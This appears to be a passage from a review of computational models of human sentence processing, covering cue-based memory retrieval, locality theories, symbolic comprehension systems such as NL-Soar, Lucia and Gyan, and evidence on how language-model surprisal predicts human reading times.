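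The table simplifies what the 2005 program did at a main verb. The program predicts a clause when it reads "The", and attaches the first noun phrase to that clause as its subject. At the main verb it retrieves the predicted clause rather than the noun. In the trace that Lewis and Vasishth printed for "The lawyer that the editor hired admired the writer", the retrieval at "admired" takes 78 ms and two rules take 50 ms each, so attaching the verb takes 178 ms. "Hired" takes 240 ms, for three rules (150 ms) and two retrievals (33 and 57 ms), because the parser also has to find the phrase that serves as the verb's object. Later studies usually assume that the verb retrieves its noun, which changes the predictions because the competitors at the main verb are then other nouns instead of other clauses.

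### Counting distance instead of time

An older theory, Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory (1998, 2000), gives the same verbs scores that anyone can work out on paper. A word costs one unit if it introduces a new person, thing or event. Connecting it to an earlier word costs one more unit for each new person, thing or event introduced since then. "Admitted" scores 3, one for introducing an event and two because the senator and the attack come between it and "reporter". "Attacked" also scores 3, because the link from its missing object back to "that" spans the same two. In "The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error", where the reporter is the subject of the relative clause, "attacked" scores only 1. The theory also adds a storage cost for everything the reader is still waiting for, which after "the senator" includes two verbs.

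Lewis and Vasishth reject the idea that holding on to a prediction takes effort. In their model, unused chunks decay, and the effort comes from retrieving them. The model also measures distance only in time. Its predictions therefore differ from Gibson's for sentences such as "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story", which Daniel Grodner and Gibson gave to readers. Gibson's count is 4 at "hoped" and 3 at "sent", so it predicts more difficulty at "hoped". People were slower at "sent", as the retrieval model predicts because they also have to search for the verb's object.

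The evidence on storage is mixed. Grodner, Gibson and Tunstall compared the same words in a clause where the reader was waiting for a missing noun and in one where nothing was missing. Readers took 142 ms longer in total on the first, and the retrieval model accounted for only 48 ms of that. In an experiment by Van Dyke and Lewis, readers were no slower on the stretch where Gibson's theory predicts a higher storage load.

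Gibson's counts have also been poor general predictors of reading times for ordinary English text. In *Category Locality Theory* (2024), Isono attributed this to the grammar behind the counts and replaced it with combinatory categorial grammar, in which "the senator attacked" is a single piece that still needs a noun phrase to complete it. The theory assumes that readers compress what they have read as far as the grammar allows, and it calculates the memory demands of combining the compressed pieces. Isono reported that these demands predict reading times for a collection of English stories.

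Category locality theory also makes predictions about verb-final languages. If readers have to retrieve a verb's nouns when they reach the verb, they should read it more slowly when the nouns are farther away. Studies of verb-final languages have often not found this slowdown, as Isono and Hirose (2023) point out in *Pre-verb reactivation of arguments in sentence processing*, and some studies of German, Hindi and Japanese have even found faster reading at more distant verbs. In categorial grammar, the nouns before a verb can combine with one another, so the reader reaches the verb with a single, recently updated piece, and category locality theory predicts no slowdown. *Modeling memory effects in a head-final language with category locality* (Isono, Kajikawa and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to a verb-final language. The retrieval model can also produce the speed-up if the intervening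 words reactivate the chunk that the verb needs, as in the 21 ms calculation above, but the modeller then has to specify which words reactivate it.

### Five experiments and one adjustable number

Lewis and Vasishth ran their parser on the sentences from five published experiments. They adjusted only F, and kept it at 140 ms throughout. Some of the differences between conditions, with the model's predictions, were:

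| Slowdown | Readers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Object rather than subject relative clause, at the verb inside it | 67 ms | 105 ms |
| The same comparison, at the main verb | −4 ms | 27 ms |
| Subject far from its verb rather than next to it | 85 ms | 62 ms |
| Garden path ("The assistant forgot the student was standing…") | 61 ms | 65 ms |
| Additional clause between subject and verb, same length | 56 ms | 29 ms |
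| More words between subject and verb | −44 ms | 39 ms |

The third row is from work by Brian McElree and colleagues, who measured how soon after the last word people could judge sentences such as "The book that the editor admired ripped". A clause between "book" and "ripped" slowed them by about 85 ms, but longer or more complicated material didn't slow them further, except where one object relative sat inside another. Searching back through the sentence word by word would take more time in longer sentences. The result fits retrieval by features, which compares all the candidates at once.

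The last two rows come from an experiment in which Van Dyke and Lewis compared "the student who was waiting for the exam was standing" with "the student who knew that the exam was important was standing". The second version contains an additional clause that competes for retrieval at "was standing", and it slowed readers by 56 ms. Lengthening the sentence alone did not slow them. Lewis and Vasishth concluded that their model overestimates the effect of length and underestimates interference.

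The model has only one adjustable number for five experiments, but the modeller also decides what the rules do and which features a chunk has. Lewis and Vasishth replied that reading is too fast to leave much freedom in these choices, because one additional rule would add 50 ms to the reading time of a word.

A sixth simulation suggests why people find doubly embedded clauses so hard, as in "The lamb that the girl that the dog chased fed remained calm". When the parser reaches the verbs, it has two unfinished relative clauses in memory that differ only in their order, which it does not record. With random noise in the activations, it often attaches a verb to the wrong clause. Sometimes it completes the predicted main clause with the second verb, which leaves nowhere to attach the last verb. The parser fails because the chunks for the two relative clauses are too similar, even though its memory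 is not full.

People fail on these sentences too. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, showed each participant one sentence, word by word, and then asked a question about it. Participants answered 32.3 per cent of the questions correctly after doubly embedded sentences, and 36.9 per cent after sentences with two similar nouns, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98 and 100 per cent on the same questions. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that language models have a larger working memory than people. If so, their success on these sentences counts against them as models of human readers.

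### When a competitor speeds readers up

The model's most unusual prediction is that a plural noun that isn't the subject can make an ungrammatical verb easier to read. "The key to the cabinets are" and "The key to the cabinet are" are both ungrammatical, but readers slow down less at "are" in the first. Timkey and Linzen (2023) set out the standard explanation in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*. "Are" provides one cue for a subject, which "key" matches, and another for a plural, which "cabinets" matches. Because each cue matches only one noun, the nouns do not weaken each other's support. They end up about equally active, and noise determines which one the reader retrieves.

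The same noise makes retrieval faster on average. Suppose that retrieving "key" takes 50 ms half the time and 90 ms the other half, an average of 70 ms. If "cabinets" has the same odds and the reader takes whichever comes first, retrieval takes 90 ms only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average drops to 60 ms. But in the grammatical "The keys to the cabinets are", "keys" matches both cues and shares one of them with "cabinets", so "cabinets" should slow the reader.

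In *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019) tested whether this pattern depends on the model's settings. They ran the model with 10,980 combinations of five settings: F (61 values), the noise, the maximum association, a penalty for mismatched features and a threshold below which retrieval fails. The size of the effects varied, but no combination reversed their direction. Effects in the opposite direction would therefore be evidence against the model, whereas surprisal theory has no such clear test as long as any network may supply the probabilities.

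Engelmann and colleagues then compared the predictions with the results in *Similarity-based interference in sentence comprehension* (Jäger, Engelmann and Vasishth, 2017), a review of 110 experimental comparisons. They used the review's statistical analysis, which included 77 of those comparisons. Some of this evidence concerns words such as "himself" and "each other", which readers also have to link to an earlier noun.

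| Relation | Right noun matches every cue | Right noun matches only some |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of a competitor | slower | faster |
| Subject and verb, agreement in number | no clear effect | faster |
| Subject and verb, other features | slower | no data |
| "Himself", "each other" | no clear effect | slower |

The model was right about two of the five conditions that have data and plainly wrong about one, the slowdown for "himself" and "each other". But many of the experiments were small, and a larger one later overturned that result. Jäger, Mertzen, Van Dyke and Vasishth (2020) tracked the eyes of 181 people, compared with 40 in an influential earlier study. When "themselves" ungrammatically had to refer to a singular subject, a plural competitor shortened the total time readers spent on the word, as the model predicts.

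Small samples are now a less convincing explanation for the missing slowdown in grammatical sentences. The predicted effect is modest (13 ms in the example of the reporter and the senator), so a small experiment could easily miss it. *Memory Retrieval in Online Sentence Parsing* (Fujita, 2024) therefore reports two experiments with 640 readers each. They used sentences like "John said that the girls recently all walked back home", where the reader has to connect "all" to a plural noun. A competing plural noun affected the reading of ungrammatical sentences, but there was no clear evidence of interference in grammatical ones.

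One alternative is to multiply the cue matches instead of adding them. If a match counts 0.99 and a mismatch 0.01, a noun that matches both cues scores 0.98 and one that matches a single cue scores 0.01, so the reader finds the right noun about 99 per cent of the time and the competitor hardly matters. This explains the grammatical sentences. But in ungrammatical ones no noun matches both cues, so the reader has to search again whichever noun is retrieved first, and the rule wrongly predicts no effect. Fujita's model gives grammatical structure a heavy weight and adds a stage of revision after a bad retrieval. Its simulations match his results, but he designed it to reconcile those results with cue-based retrieval, so the match is not an independent test.

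Engelmann and colleagues also revised the 2005 model so that a noun can be more active because it is prominent, for instance as the topic of the conversation, and a cue can be associated with several features to different degrees. In the revised model, a very prominent competitor speeds up reading even in grammatical sentences, because readers often retrieve it by mistake and do so quickly. The model accounts for more of the published results, partly because it rules out fewer possible results. Because most of the experiments were small, Engelmann and colleagues did not claim to have shown which version is right. *Individual Differences in Cue Weighting in Sentence Comprehension* examines another possible source of variation, which is how much weight different readers give each cue.

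### From retrieval times to eye movements

The retrieval model predicts one reading time for each word and assumes that words are read in order, which suits self-paced reading. But in ordinary reading, only about half of all eye movements go to the next word. Rabe, Paape and colleagues (2023) combined the retrieval model with SWIFT, an established model of eye-movement control, in *SEAM*.

In SWIFT, readers process several words around the point of gaze at once. Each word has an activation that rises while the reader is recognising it and falls afterwards. A timer largely determines when the eyes move, and the more active a word is, the more likely it is to be the next target, even if it is much earlier in the sentence. The retrieval model represents how words combine, which SWIFT does not. Activation links the two models, so a retrieval at a verb can affect where the eyes go next.

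Rabe and colleagues first simulated data with known settings and checked that their statistical method could recover them. They then fitted SEAM to an eye-tracking experiment in which, for example, people read about an attorney who often complained about the pay at a firm. A clause about a secretary who had forgotten a visitor's importance separated "attorney" from "complained", so readers had to retrieve "attorney" across ten other words, with the secretary and the visitor as competitors. SEAM reproduced the eye-movement patterns that this interference causes. Readers reread in only a minority of trials, even in difficult sentences, so the model must also account for why they usually do not look back at "attorney". Rabe and colleagues call SEAM a proof of concept that still needs testing on a comprehensive set of benchmark data. Joining the models also means estimating many more settings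 than the single one that Lewis and Vasishth adjusted.

### Distance and embedding in a large experiment

The experiments that Lewis and Vasishth modelled were mostly small. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, collected 40,800 observations from 475 people, who read sentences online one word at a time. Each set of sentences kept the same main subject and verb and varied what stood between them. For "The violinist … leaves the stage", the versions and the average times at the main verb across all sets were:

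| Between "violinist" and "leaves" | Words | Time at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 490 ms |
| in the large orchestra | 4 | 512 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 4 | 539 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 4 | 583 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 9 | 504 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 9 | 553 ms |

After allowing for word length and frequency, Nusbaumer and colleagues estimated that each intervening word adds about 3 ms. Structure had a larger effect. With four intervening words, a simple phrase added 22 ms, a subject relative clause 49 ms and an object relative clause 93 ms. Both the retrieval model and Gibson's theory attribute difficulty to embedded clauses. But in the object relative, the embedded verb "followed" comes immediately before the main verb "leaves", and its difficulty may carry over to the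 next word. Grodner and Gibson had raised this objection to an earlier experiment. When they separated the two verbs, object relatives were no slower than subject relatives at the main verb.

None of these theories predicts that readers would be faster with two embedded clauses than with one. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that the first clause may prepare readers for the second. Alternatively, some readers may have lost track of the structure and stopped trying to connect the verb to its subject, which would fit the low scores in the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues. The data can't settle this because, due to a programming error, the experiment saved only each participant's overall score on the comprehension questions.

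Nusbaumer and colleagues also computed surprisal for the same sentences from eleven language models. Two were n-gram models, which consider only the last few words. Six were transformers, the standard type of large language model, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The other three were Mamba models, which compress earlier text into a running summary. Across all words, every model's surprisal correlated with reading times at 0.51 to 0.53. At the main verb, with four words in between, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.39 for the neural models and to about 0.15 for the n-gram models. The neural models still ranked the three four-word versions in the same order as readers.

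The predicted delays were far too small. Nusbaumer and colleagues used reading times for a separate collection of stories to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, and four of the models gave a usable rate. For the object relative, those four predicted effects between −1.4 and 2.0 ms, but readers took 93 ms longer. Even if some of the 93 ms carried over from the previous verb, the gap remains large. Adding the distance between subject and verb to a statistical model that already included surprisal also improved its predictions, so surprisal had not captured the effect of distance. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human reading times helped with garden paths but largely failed for relative clauses.

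Larger models were no better at the main verb. The best result at a distance of nine words, a correlation of 0.41, came from the smallest Mamba model, whose compressed memory may favour recent words in a way that resembles human forgetting. Nusbaumer and colleagues recommend giving language models explicit memory limits instead of making them larger. Attention, the part of a neural network that draws on earlier words according to how well they match the current one, is already a form of retrieval. Timkey and Linzen had already restricted the memory capacity of their model in 2023, and it showed interference like that of human readers.

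## Can rule-based models understand ordinary text?

Lewis and Vasishth's program could parse the sentences of five experiments because they had given it the rules those sentences required. Most models of reading difficulty have a grammar written for the sentences under study. Newspaper readers meet constructions that no experimenter has chosen, and they also work out what the sentences are about. A few researchers have tried to extend interpretable models to handle more kinds of sentences and to represent meaning.

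### Building and repairing in NL-Soar

*An Architecturally-based Theory of Human Sentence Comprehension* (Lewis, 1993) presents NL-Soar, a comprehension program written in the cognitive architecture Soar. A Soar program works through a series of operators, small steps that each change the contents of working memory. NL-Soar's operators build an utterance model, which is a parse of the sentence, and a situation model, which represents the people, things and events the sentence is about.

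In "The girl knew the lamb was calm", a link operator first attaches "the lamb" as the object of "knew". When "was" arrives and needs a subject, a snip operator cuts that link, and the program reattaches "the lamb" as the subject of "was". Readers hardly notice this change. The snip operator can only cut links close to the conflict, so it cannot make some repairs, and Lewis identified these cases with garden paths. The program's trace lists its operators, which shows which link it failed to cut.

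Lewis applied the theory to more than 100 types of structure and reported a success rate of about 90 per cent. Most of the structures came in contrasting sets, such as garden paths and harmless ambiguities, or impossible embeddings and acceptable ones. The score measures how often the theory predicts trouble where people have it, not how much ordinary text the program can interpret.

### "The red is nice", word by word

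Jerry Ball's team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory aimed to model ordinary English from the start. In *A Naturalistic, Functional Approach to Modeling Language Comprehension* (2008), Ball argued that a system is of little use if it models garden-path sentences but can't handle everyday ones. He proposed postponing detailed comparisons with experiments until a broad model worked, because tuning it to one set of data would disrupt the work.

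The model runs in ACT-R, the architecture that Lewis and Vasishth used. Each word activates several possible constructions in parallel, and the model selects one and attaches it at once. For "The red is nice", the steps are:

| Word | What the model adds | What it then expects |
|---|---|---|
| The | a noun phrase | a noun |
| red | a modifier inside the noun phrase | a noun |
| is | a clause, with "the red" as its subject | a predicate |
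| nice | "nice" as the predicate | nothing more |

When the expected noun doesn't follow "the red", Ball's model still accepts the phrase as a subject, as a person would when choosing between a red cup and a blue one. It also waits for good evidence before starting a clause. It starts one only at "is", because "the" is a poor sign that a whole sentence will follow, whereas Lewis and Vasishth's parser predicts a clause as soon as it reads "The".

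A model that commits to one analysis must be able to revise it. In "the airspeed restriction", the model first takes "airspeed" to be the main noun. When it reaches "restriction", it makes that the main noun and "airspeed" a modifier, without going back over the earlier words. Ball calls this context accommodation, and notes that the final structure looks as if the model had considered "airspeed" a modifier all along. Anyone can follow the change in the trace of rules and memory contents. But the final structure consists of labels such as subject, head and modifier, and Ball conceded in 2008 that it fell short of a human's understanding of the sentence.

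To achieve broad coverage, the model also needed dozens of additional memory buffers, whereas other ACT-R models add one or two, as Ball reported in *Explorations in ACT-R Based Cognitive Modeling* (2011). In "What did he eat?", for example, a special buffer holds "what" until the verb arrives. The buffer has room for only one such word, which also explains why "What do you think who wants to eat?" is ungrammatical. But the model reads buffers instantly, so a word stored there takes no time to retrieve and is not subject to interference from similar words. Ball therefore gained coverage partly by relaxing the memory limits that the retrieval model's predictions depend on.

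Even so, the model reads more slowly than people, at about 150 words a minute in simulated time compared with 200 to 300 for adults. That is 400 ms a word, enough for eight rules of 50 ms each, while human readers would have time for only four to six.

### Sentences that a robot can act on

Lindes set a stricter test in *Constructing Meaning in Small Increments* (2020) by asking whether the program produces a message that an agent can act on. His program, Lucia, runs in Soar as part of a robotic agent. Its grammar consists of constructions, each pairing a form with a meaning. The form may be a single word or a pattern such as a verb followed by a noun phrase.

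For each word, Lucia first selects a construction for that word. It adds this to the meaning built so far and then grounds it, which means connecting it to something the agent knows or perceives. If a larger pattern now fits, Lucia selects, adds and grounds that too, and repeats the cycle until no pattern applies. In Lindes's example, an instruction to pick up an object yields eight such pieces of meaning. A final step reduces them to a message that names the action and the object, which the robot has already identified among the things it can see. The order of the pieces is the trace, so if the robot picks up the wrong object, a researcher can look for the step that connected the phrase to it.

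Lewis claimed that NL-Soar interprets sentences immediately, but Lindes denied that Lewis's programs interpret them fully or immediately. The two seem to mean different things by "immediate interpretation", since Lindes wants each piece of meaning connected to the agent's surroundings right away.

In *Linguistics for the Age of AI* (2021), Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg give agents a larger store of knowledge about the world. Their lexicon links each sense of a word to a concept in an ontology, a hand-built inventory of things, events and their possible properties. An agent looks for a combination of senses that fits both the grammar and the ontology. For "The girl fed the lamb", the result would be a feeding event with the girl as the feeder and the lamb as the one fed. The agent also judges whether an interpretation is good enough to act on, so it can work with an incomplete one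 or ask for help. Its trace includes the chosen senses and their concepts, so people can correct a wrong choice in the lexicon or the ontology.

Other researchers built constructions into computer systems without trying to model human processing. Luc Steels's Fluid Construction Grammar uses the same constructions to interpret and produce sentences. Lindes objected that such systems do not interpret sentences word by word or rely on general cognitive abilities. *Knowledge-Driven Natural Language Understanding of English Text and Its Applications* describes how to save some of the labour by using VerbNet, an existing lexicon of English verbs, to turn parses into statements that a reasoning program can use and justify.

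### What the systems covered

The three cognitive models with published figures differ in what their builders counted:

| Model | Hand-written knowledge | Sentences | What the researcher checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL-Soar, 1993 | grammar and operators | over 100 types of structure | whether predicted difficulty matched people's, about 90% |
| Ball's model, 2011 | 59,000 word entries, about 750 rules | a broad range of English constructions | speed, 150 words a minute |
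| Lucia, 2020 | grammar of constructions | several hundred about games, puzzles and robot navigation | whether the meaning was right for the agent to act on |

Ball's team had been working on its model since 2002. His goal was to handle unrestricted text as well as the leading statistical parsers, but he gave no accuracy score to show how close the model came. Lindes had the clearest evidence of understanding, though only for a small world whose objects and actions the agent already knows. He wrote that his model, Lucia, can interpret several orders of magnitude more sentences than he used to develop it, but will never match the generality of human comprehension.

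### Why people had to write the knowledge, and why that stalled

Lindes extended Lucia's grammar one sentence at a time. When the program failed on a sentence, he worked out what knowledge was missing and added it by hand. The addition often worked for many other sentences too. Lindes suspects that children learn in similarly small steps, but Lucia cannot learn constructions on its own.

Each addition to the grammar can also cause problems in other sentences. In the small grammar for "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", only "fed" has two categories, so the sentence has two possible sets of labels. English also allows "lamb" as a verb (ewes lamb in spring) and "calm" as a noun and a verb. Once the grammar includes those, the same seven words have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible sets of labels. The modeller then needs rules that exclude the wrong labels here but still allow them in sentences where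 they are right. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano describe early symbolic AI in general as easy to trace but brittle and hard to scale.

Mitchell Marcus, a computational linguist, concluded in 2007 that nobody could build a large language-processing system without machine learning. Ball admitted that learned parsers outperformed hand-built ones on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of text that linguists had parsed, much of it from the *Wall Street Journal*. But he questioned what the learned parsers had learned, because some had thousands of categories with no counterpart in linguistics and researchers often tested them on more *Wall Street Journal* text. Fong and Berwick had found that one such parser decided where to attach a phrase based partly on whether the noun after the verb was "milk".

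Ball blamed earlier failures on bad design. Many programs had finished the grammatical analysis before considering meaning, which left them with too many possible parses. He suggested people should choose the categories and let statistics supply the frequencies, as in the probabilistic grammars that Hale used. He hoped such a system would eventually beat the learned systems. Instead, neural language models overtook both by learning from plain text, without anyone choosing the categories.

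### Is a grammar of 59,000 entries still readable?

Ball's entry for the present-tense form of "get" has 27 filled-in lines, which give its letters, stem and tense, the kind of subject it agrees with, and that it takes an object. Anyone who learns the notation can check such an entry. An expert who spent one minute on each of the 59,000 entries would need about 980 hours, or half a working year, to read them all once.

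The rules are fewer but harder to understand together. At each step, ACT-R runs the matching rule with the highest utility score. Ball gives specialised rules higher utility than general ones. A person can therefore understand every line of a rule and still not know when it will run, because that depends on which of the other 750 or so rules also match.

Some rules exist only because of the notation. ACT-R lets each type of chunk belong to only one larger type, so Ball had to class "who" and "what" as question words and not as pronouns. The pronoun rules therefore don't apply to them, and the model needs separate rules that do the same thing. Anyone who changes one set has to remember the other. In the small grammar, a reader could delete "Part: fed" and predict every consequence, but predicting the effects of a change here would usually require running the model on many sentences.

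At eight rules a word, a ten-word sentence involves no more than about 80 rules, so a patient reader can go through all of them. According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), interpretability by design depends on limiting the complexity of the symbolic reasoning. Ball's model meets this condition for each sentence it processes, though hardly for the grammar as a whole, and so is still more interpretable than a neural language model.

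### Gyan, a language model without a transformer

In *Gyan*, Srinivasan, Jatav and colleagues (2026) present a commercial system as an explainable language model that does not use a transformer. They draw on theories of how clauses in a text relate to one another and how sentences express who does what to whom. Srinivasan and Jatav (2024) describe the design in more detail in *Explainable natural language understanding platform*, a patent owned by the company Gyan.

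The system first identifies the type of document, such as a news article, an email or a contract, because each has a typical structure. It then runs ready-made programs that label parts of speech and parse sentences, and uses rules to correct the programs' common errors. Other rules simplify the text, for example by expanding "legal and constitutional rights" to "legal rights and constitutional rights". Finally, the system builds a graph in which the nodes are concepts and the edges are the phrases that connect them. Each edge also has a general type, such as elaboration. From the question "does coffee cause an increase in blood pressure?", it extracts "coffee", "blood pressure" and the relation "cause an increase", which it can look for in document graphs.

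Gyan's explanations consist mainly of links from an answer back to passages, concepts and relations. According to the patent, the graph keeps enough information to regenerate the whole document, and users can add facts and rules for word senses without programming. When the company used the system to grade essays by ten students, the professor received a report on how it reached each grade. The professor and three assistants agreed with all the grades.

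These links show where an answer came from, but they do not guarantee that Gyan interpreted the passage correctly. If a parser attaches a phrase to the wrong noun and no rule catches the error, the graph will contain a false relation that is correctly linked to its source. The inventors write that Gyan uses no statistical machine learning to build the graph, but most ready-made parsers are trained on annotated text. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* points out that, in systems with a neural part, explaining the symbolic steps does not explain how the neural part produced the symbols.

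Gyan's published scores are high:

| Test | Gyan | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, questions about biomedical abstracts | 87.1% | GPT-4 with MedPrompt 82%, Med-PaLM 2 81.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3 88.7%, GPT-4o 88.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3% |
| MS MARCO, finding relevant passages | 100% coverage | not listed |

The first comparison is from *On the Performance of an Explainable Language Model on PubMedQA* (Srinivasan, Jatav and colleagues, 2025), and the second is from Wizwand's *Language Understanding on MMLU (AVG)* (2026). Both compare Gyan with old systems. The language models in the MMLU comparison date from 2024, and the best of them scores only 1.2 points below Gyan.

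It is also unclear how much of the MMLU score reflects the reading of text. Fierce Healthcare's *'Hallucination-free' research tool Gyan AI launches for healthcare, life sci enterprises* explains that Gyan has no training data to learn facts from and that its clients choose the documents it uses. Its result on a general knowledge exam must therefore depend on the material available to it, whereas neural models usually answer from what they learned in training.

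The tests in the patent are closer to ordinary reading, but they are small. For ten search queries, an expert judged 59 per cent of Google's results relevant, and Gyan raised this to 88 per cent. The inventors counted home pages, videos, books and shopping pages as irrelevant, which put the search engine at a disadvantage. In another trial, Gyan found 80 per cent of the topic tags that people gave to seven articles, and an unnamed language model found 20 per cent.

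Gyan does not model a human reader, however accurate it is. It labels words before parsing them, and its rules can use a later word to correct the label of an earlier one. Ball had ruled out a separate labelling pass for his own model because people interpret each word as it arrives. The design in Gyan's patent also does not calculate the probability of the next word, so it gives no surprisal values to compare with reading times.

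## Which models predict the reading of ordinary text better?

Probabilistic grammars and neural language models give a number for each word, as do n-gram models, which count how often a word follows the same few words in a large body of text. For more than twenty years, psycholinguists have ranked such models by how well they predict the time people spend on each word of a story, novel or newspaper. Gyan gives no number for each word, so researchers can't compare it with reading times.

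### How researchers measure fit

Long words and rare words take longer to read regardless of other factors. Researchers therefore start with a regression, a statistical formula that predicts the reading time of each word from its length, frequency and position in the sentence. Many also include the length and frequency of the previous word or two, because a difficult word often slows reading of the words after it. They then add a model's surprisal to this baseline and measure how much better the formula predicts the recorded times.

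The usual measure is the gain in likelihood. Suppose the baseline formula predicts 250 ms for a word, the formula with surprisal predicts 280 ms, and both have a standard deviation of 100 ms around the prediction. If the reader took 300 ms, that time is 1.11 times as likely under the second formula. The gain from surprisal on this word is the natural logarithm of 1.11, about 0.105 nats. Researchers add up or average these gains over all the words. Adding a predictor always improves the fit a little on the data used for fitting, so the more careful studies fit the formula on one part of the data and compute the gain on the rest.

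Gains from different studies are hard to compare. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) shows that the regression changes with the units into which an analyst divides the text. For example, surprisal improved the prediction of how long the eyes first rest on a word if each space counted as part of the word before it, but not if it counted as part of the word after it. Rankings are therefore most reliable within a single study.

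### A constant delay per bit

In 2024, Shain, Meister and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed the largest collection of such data until then, more than 2.2 million reading times from six English datasets:

| Dataset | Text | Readers | Words | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | short passages of American English | 35 | 7,188 | self-paced reading |
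| Dundee | newspaper articles | 10 | 51,501 | eye tracking |
| GECO | a novel by Agatha Christie | 14 | 56,440 | eye tracking |
| Provo | 55 short passages | 84 | 2,745 | eye tracking |
| Natural Stories | ten edited stories and articles | 178 | 10,256 | self-paced reading |
| Natural Stories | the same texts | 95 | 10,256 | Maze |

In the Maze task, readers see two words at each step and choose the one that continues the text.

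Shain and colleagues asked whether delay grows in proportion to surprisal. Some psychologists hold that readers prepare for likely words in advance, saving time in proportion to a word's probability. If so, a fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make no noticeable difference, because the reader had prepared for neither word. Under surprisal theory, it adds as much delay as any other tenfold fall. A third proposal is that very surprising words delay readers even more than their surprisal implies.

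To compare these proposals, Shain and colleagues predicted reading times from probability, from surprisal, and from surprisal raised to powers between one half and two. They also let a neural network regression fit a curve of any shape. On held-out data, plain surprisal predicted reading times best among the fixed shapes and probability worst, and the free curve did not improve on plain surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore seems to add about the same delay whether the word was likely or unlikely. However, the differences between neighbouring powers were small, and the best power varied between datasets and language models.

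For the Provo passages, surprisal from GPT-2 small predicted first-pass times (how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it) better than surprisal calculated from people's guesses of each next word. One reason is that there were too few guesses to measure low probabilities. Shain and colleagues leave room for effects of memory and sentence structure on reading difficulty, in addition to surprisal.

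### The ranking, and its reversal

Scott McDonald and Richard Shillcock reported in 2003 that a word's probability given only the previous word predicts how long people look at it. Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell compared n-gram models with recurrent neural networks in 2018 and found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal fitted reading times. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues reported the same trend in 2020 for a wider set of models that included recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses.

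The comparison by Shain and colleagues did not fit this pattern. They tested an n-gram model, a probabilistic context-free grammar and three transformers, and GPT-2 small predicted reading best. The n-gram model and the grammar did worse, though a person could trace their probabilities, unlike those of GPT-2 small. GPT-3 also did worse than GPT-2 small, even though it has more than 1,000 times as many parameters (numerical weights) and predicts text much better.

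Oh and Schuler (2022) had already documented this reversal in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…?* They tested 17 transformers from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on the Dundee and Natural Stories data. In every family, the fit worsened with each increase in model size.

The large models mispredicted reading times mainly on names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, while human readers tend to spend longer on names than on common nouns. On the words with the largest errors, the surprisal of the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits. Because a large model's surprisals are low overall, the regression has to assign more milliseconds to each bit, so it also predicts too much delay at words such as "would" or "because",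 on which the models differ less.

In a follow-up experiment, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of how much text it had learned from. They used eight Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, with copies saved along the way. Most of the models fitted readers best after about two billion tokens, and at that stage their size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, the smaller the model, the better it fitted. Oh and Schuler also trained some tiny models and found that the fit became worse again below a certain size, when models had only two layers and narrow internal representations.

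This is why GPT-2 still appears in so many reading studies although far better language models have existed for years. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues chose models of about its size because earlier work had reported that GPT-2 correlates best with measures of human effort. Oh and Schuler (2022) recommend small models for another reason. Researchers often include surprisal in the baseline when they test another theory, such as an effect of memory. If that surprisal comes from a model that is too good at prediction, the other theory may get credit for delays that a more human-like surprisal would have explained.

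### Why better predictors fit readers worse

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the reversal to two kinds of memory, the first of which is long-term memory for the training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers trained Llama 3, a large model from 2024, on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times more. Such a model can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it. Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg found a related effect in expert readers. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks improved its predictions for people who knew the subject, but too much of this training made the predictions worse.

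The other explanation is short-term memory. A transformer keeps an unfaded representation of every earlier word, even in a text thousands of words long. In Lewis and Vasishth's model, by contrast, a noun becomes harder to retrieve within seconds. When a passage repeats earlier text, language models predict the repeated words almost perfectly, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for both explanations as preliminary, because most of it consists of correlations in texts not designed to test memory.

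Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that in ordinary reading the eyes respond mostly to how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. They argue that the reader has too little time to build a full interpretation of the sentence before moving on. People usually look at a word for less than 250 ms, and planning and making the next eye movement takes up much of that. The decision to leave a word therefore comes at most about 450 ms after the eyes reached the previous word, when the brain is probably still working on the earlier word's meaning.

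Michaelov and Levy tested this with three families of neural models, saved at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisals resembled those of a two- or three-word n-gram model, the better they correlated with reading times in Provo and GECO. For the Pythia models and first-pass times in Provo, the resemblance to n-grams and the correlation with reading times were themselves correlated at 0.993 across the saved copies. Pythia's predictions most resemble short n-grams near the two billion training tokens that Oh and Schuler had identified.

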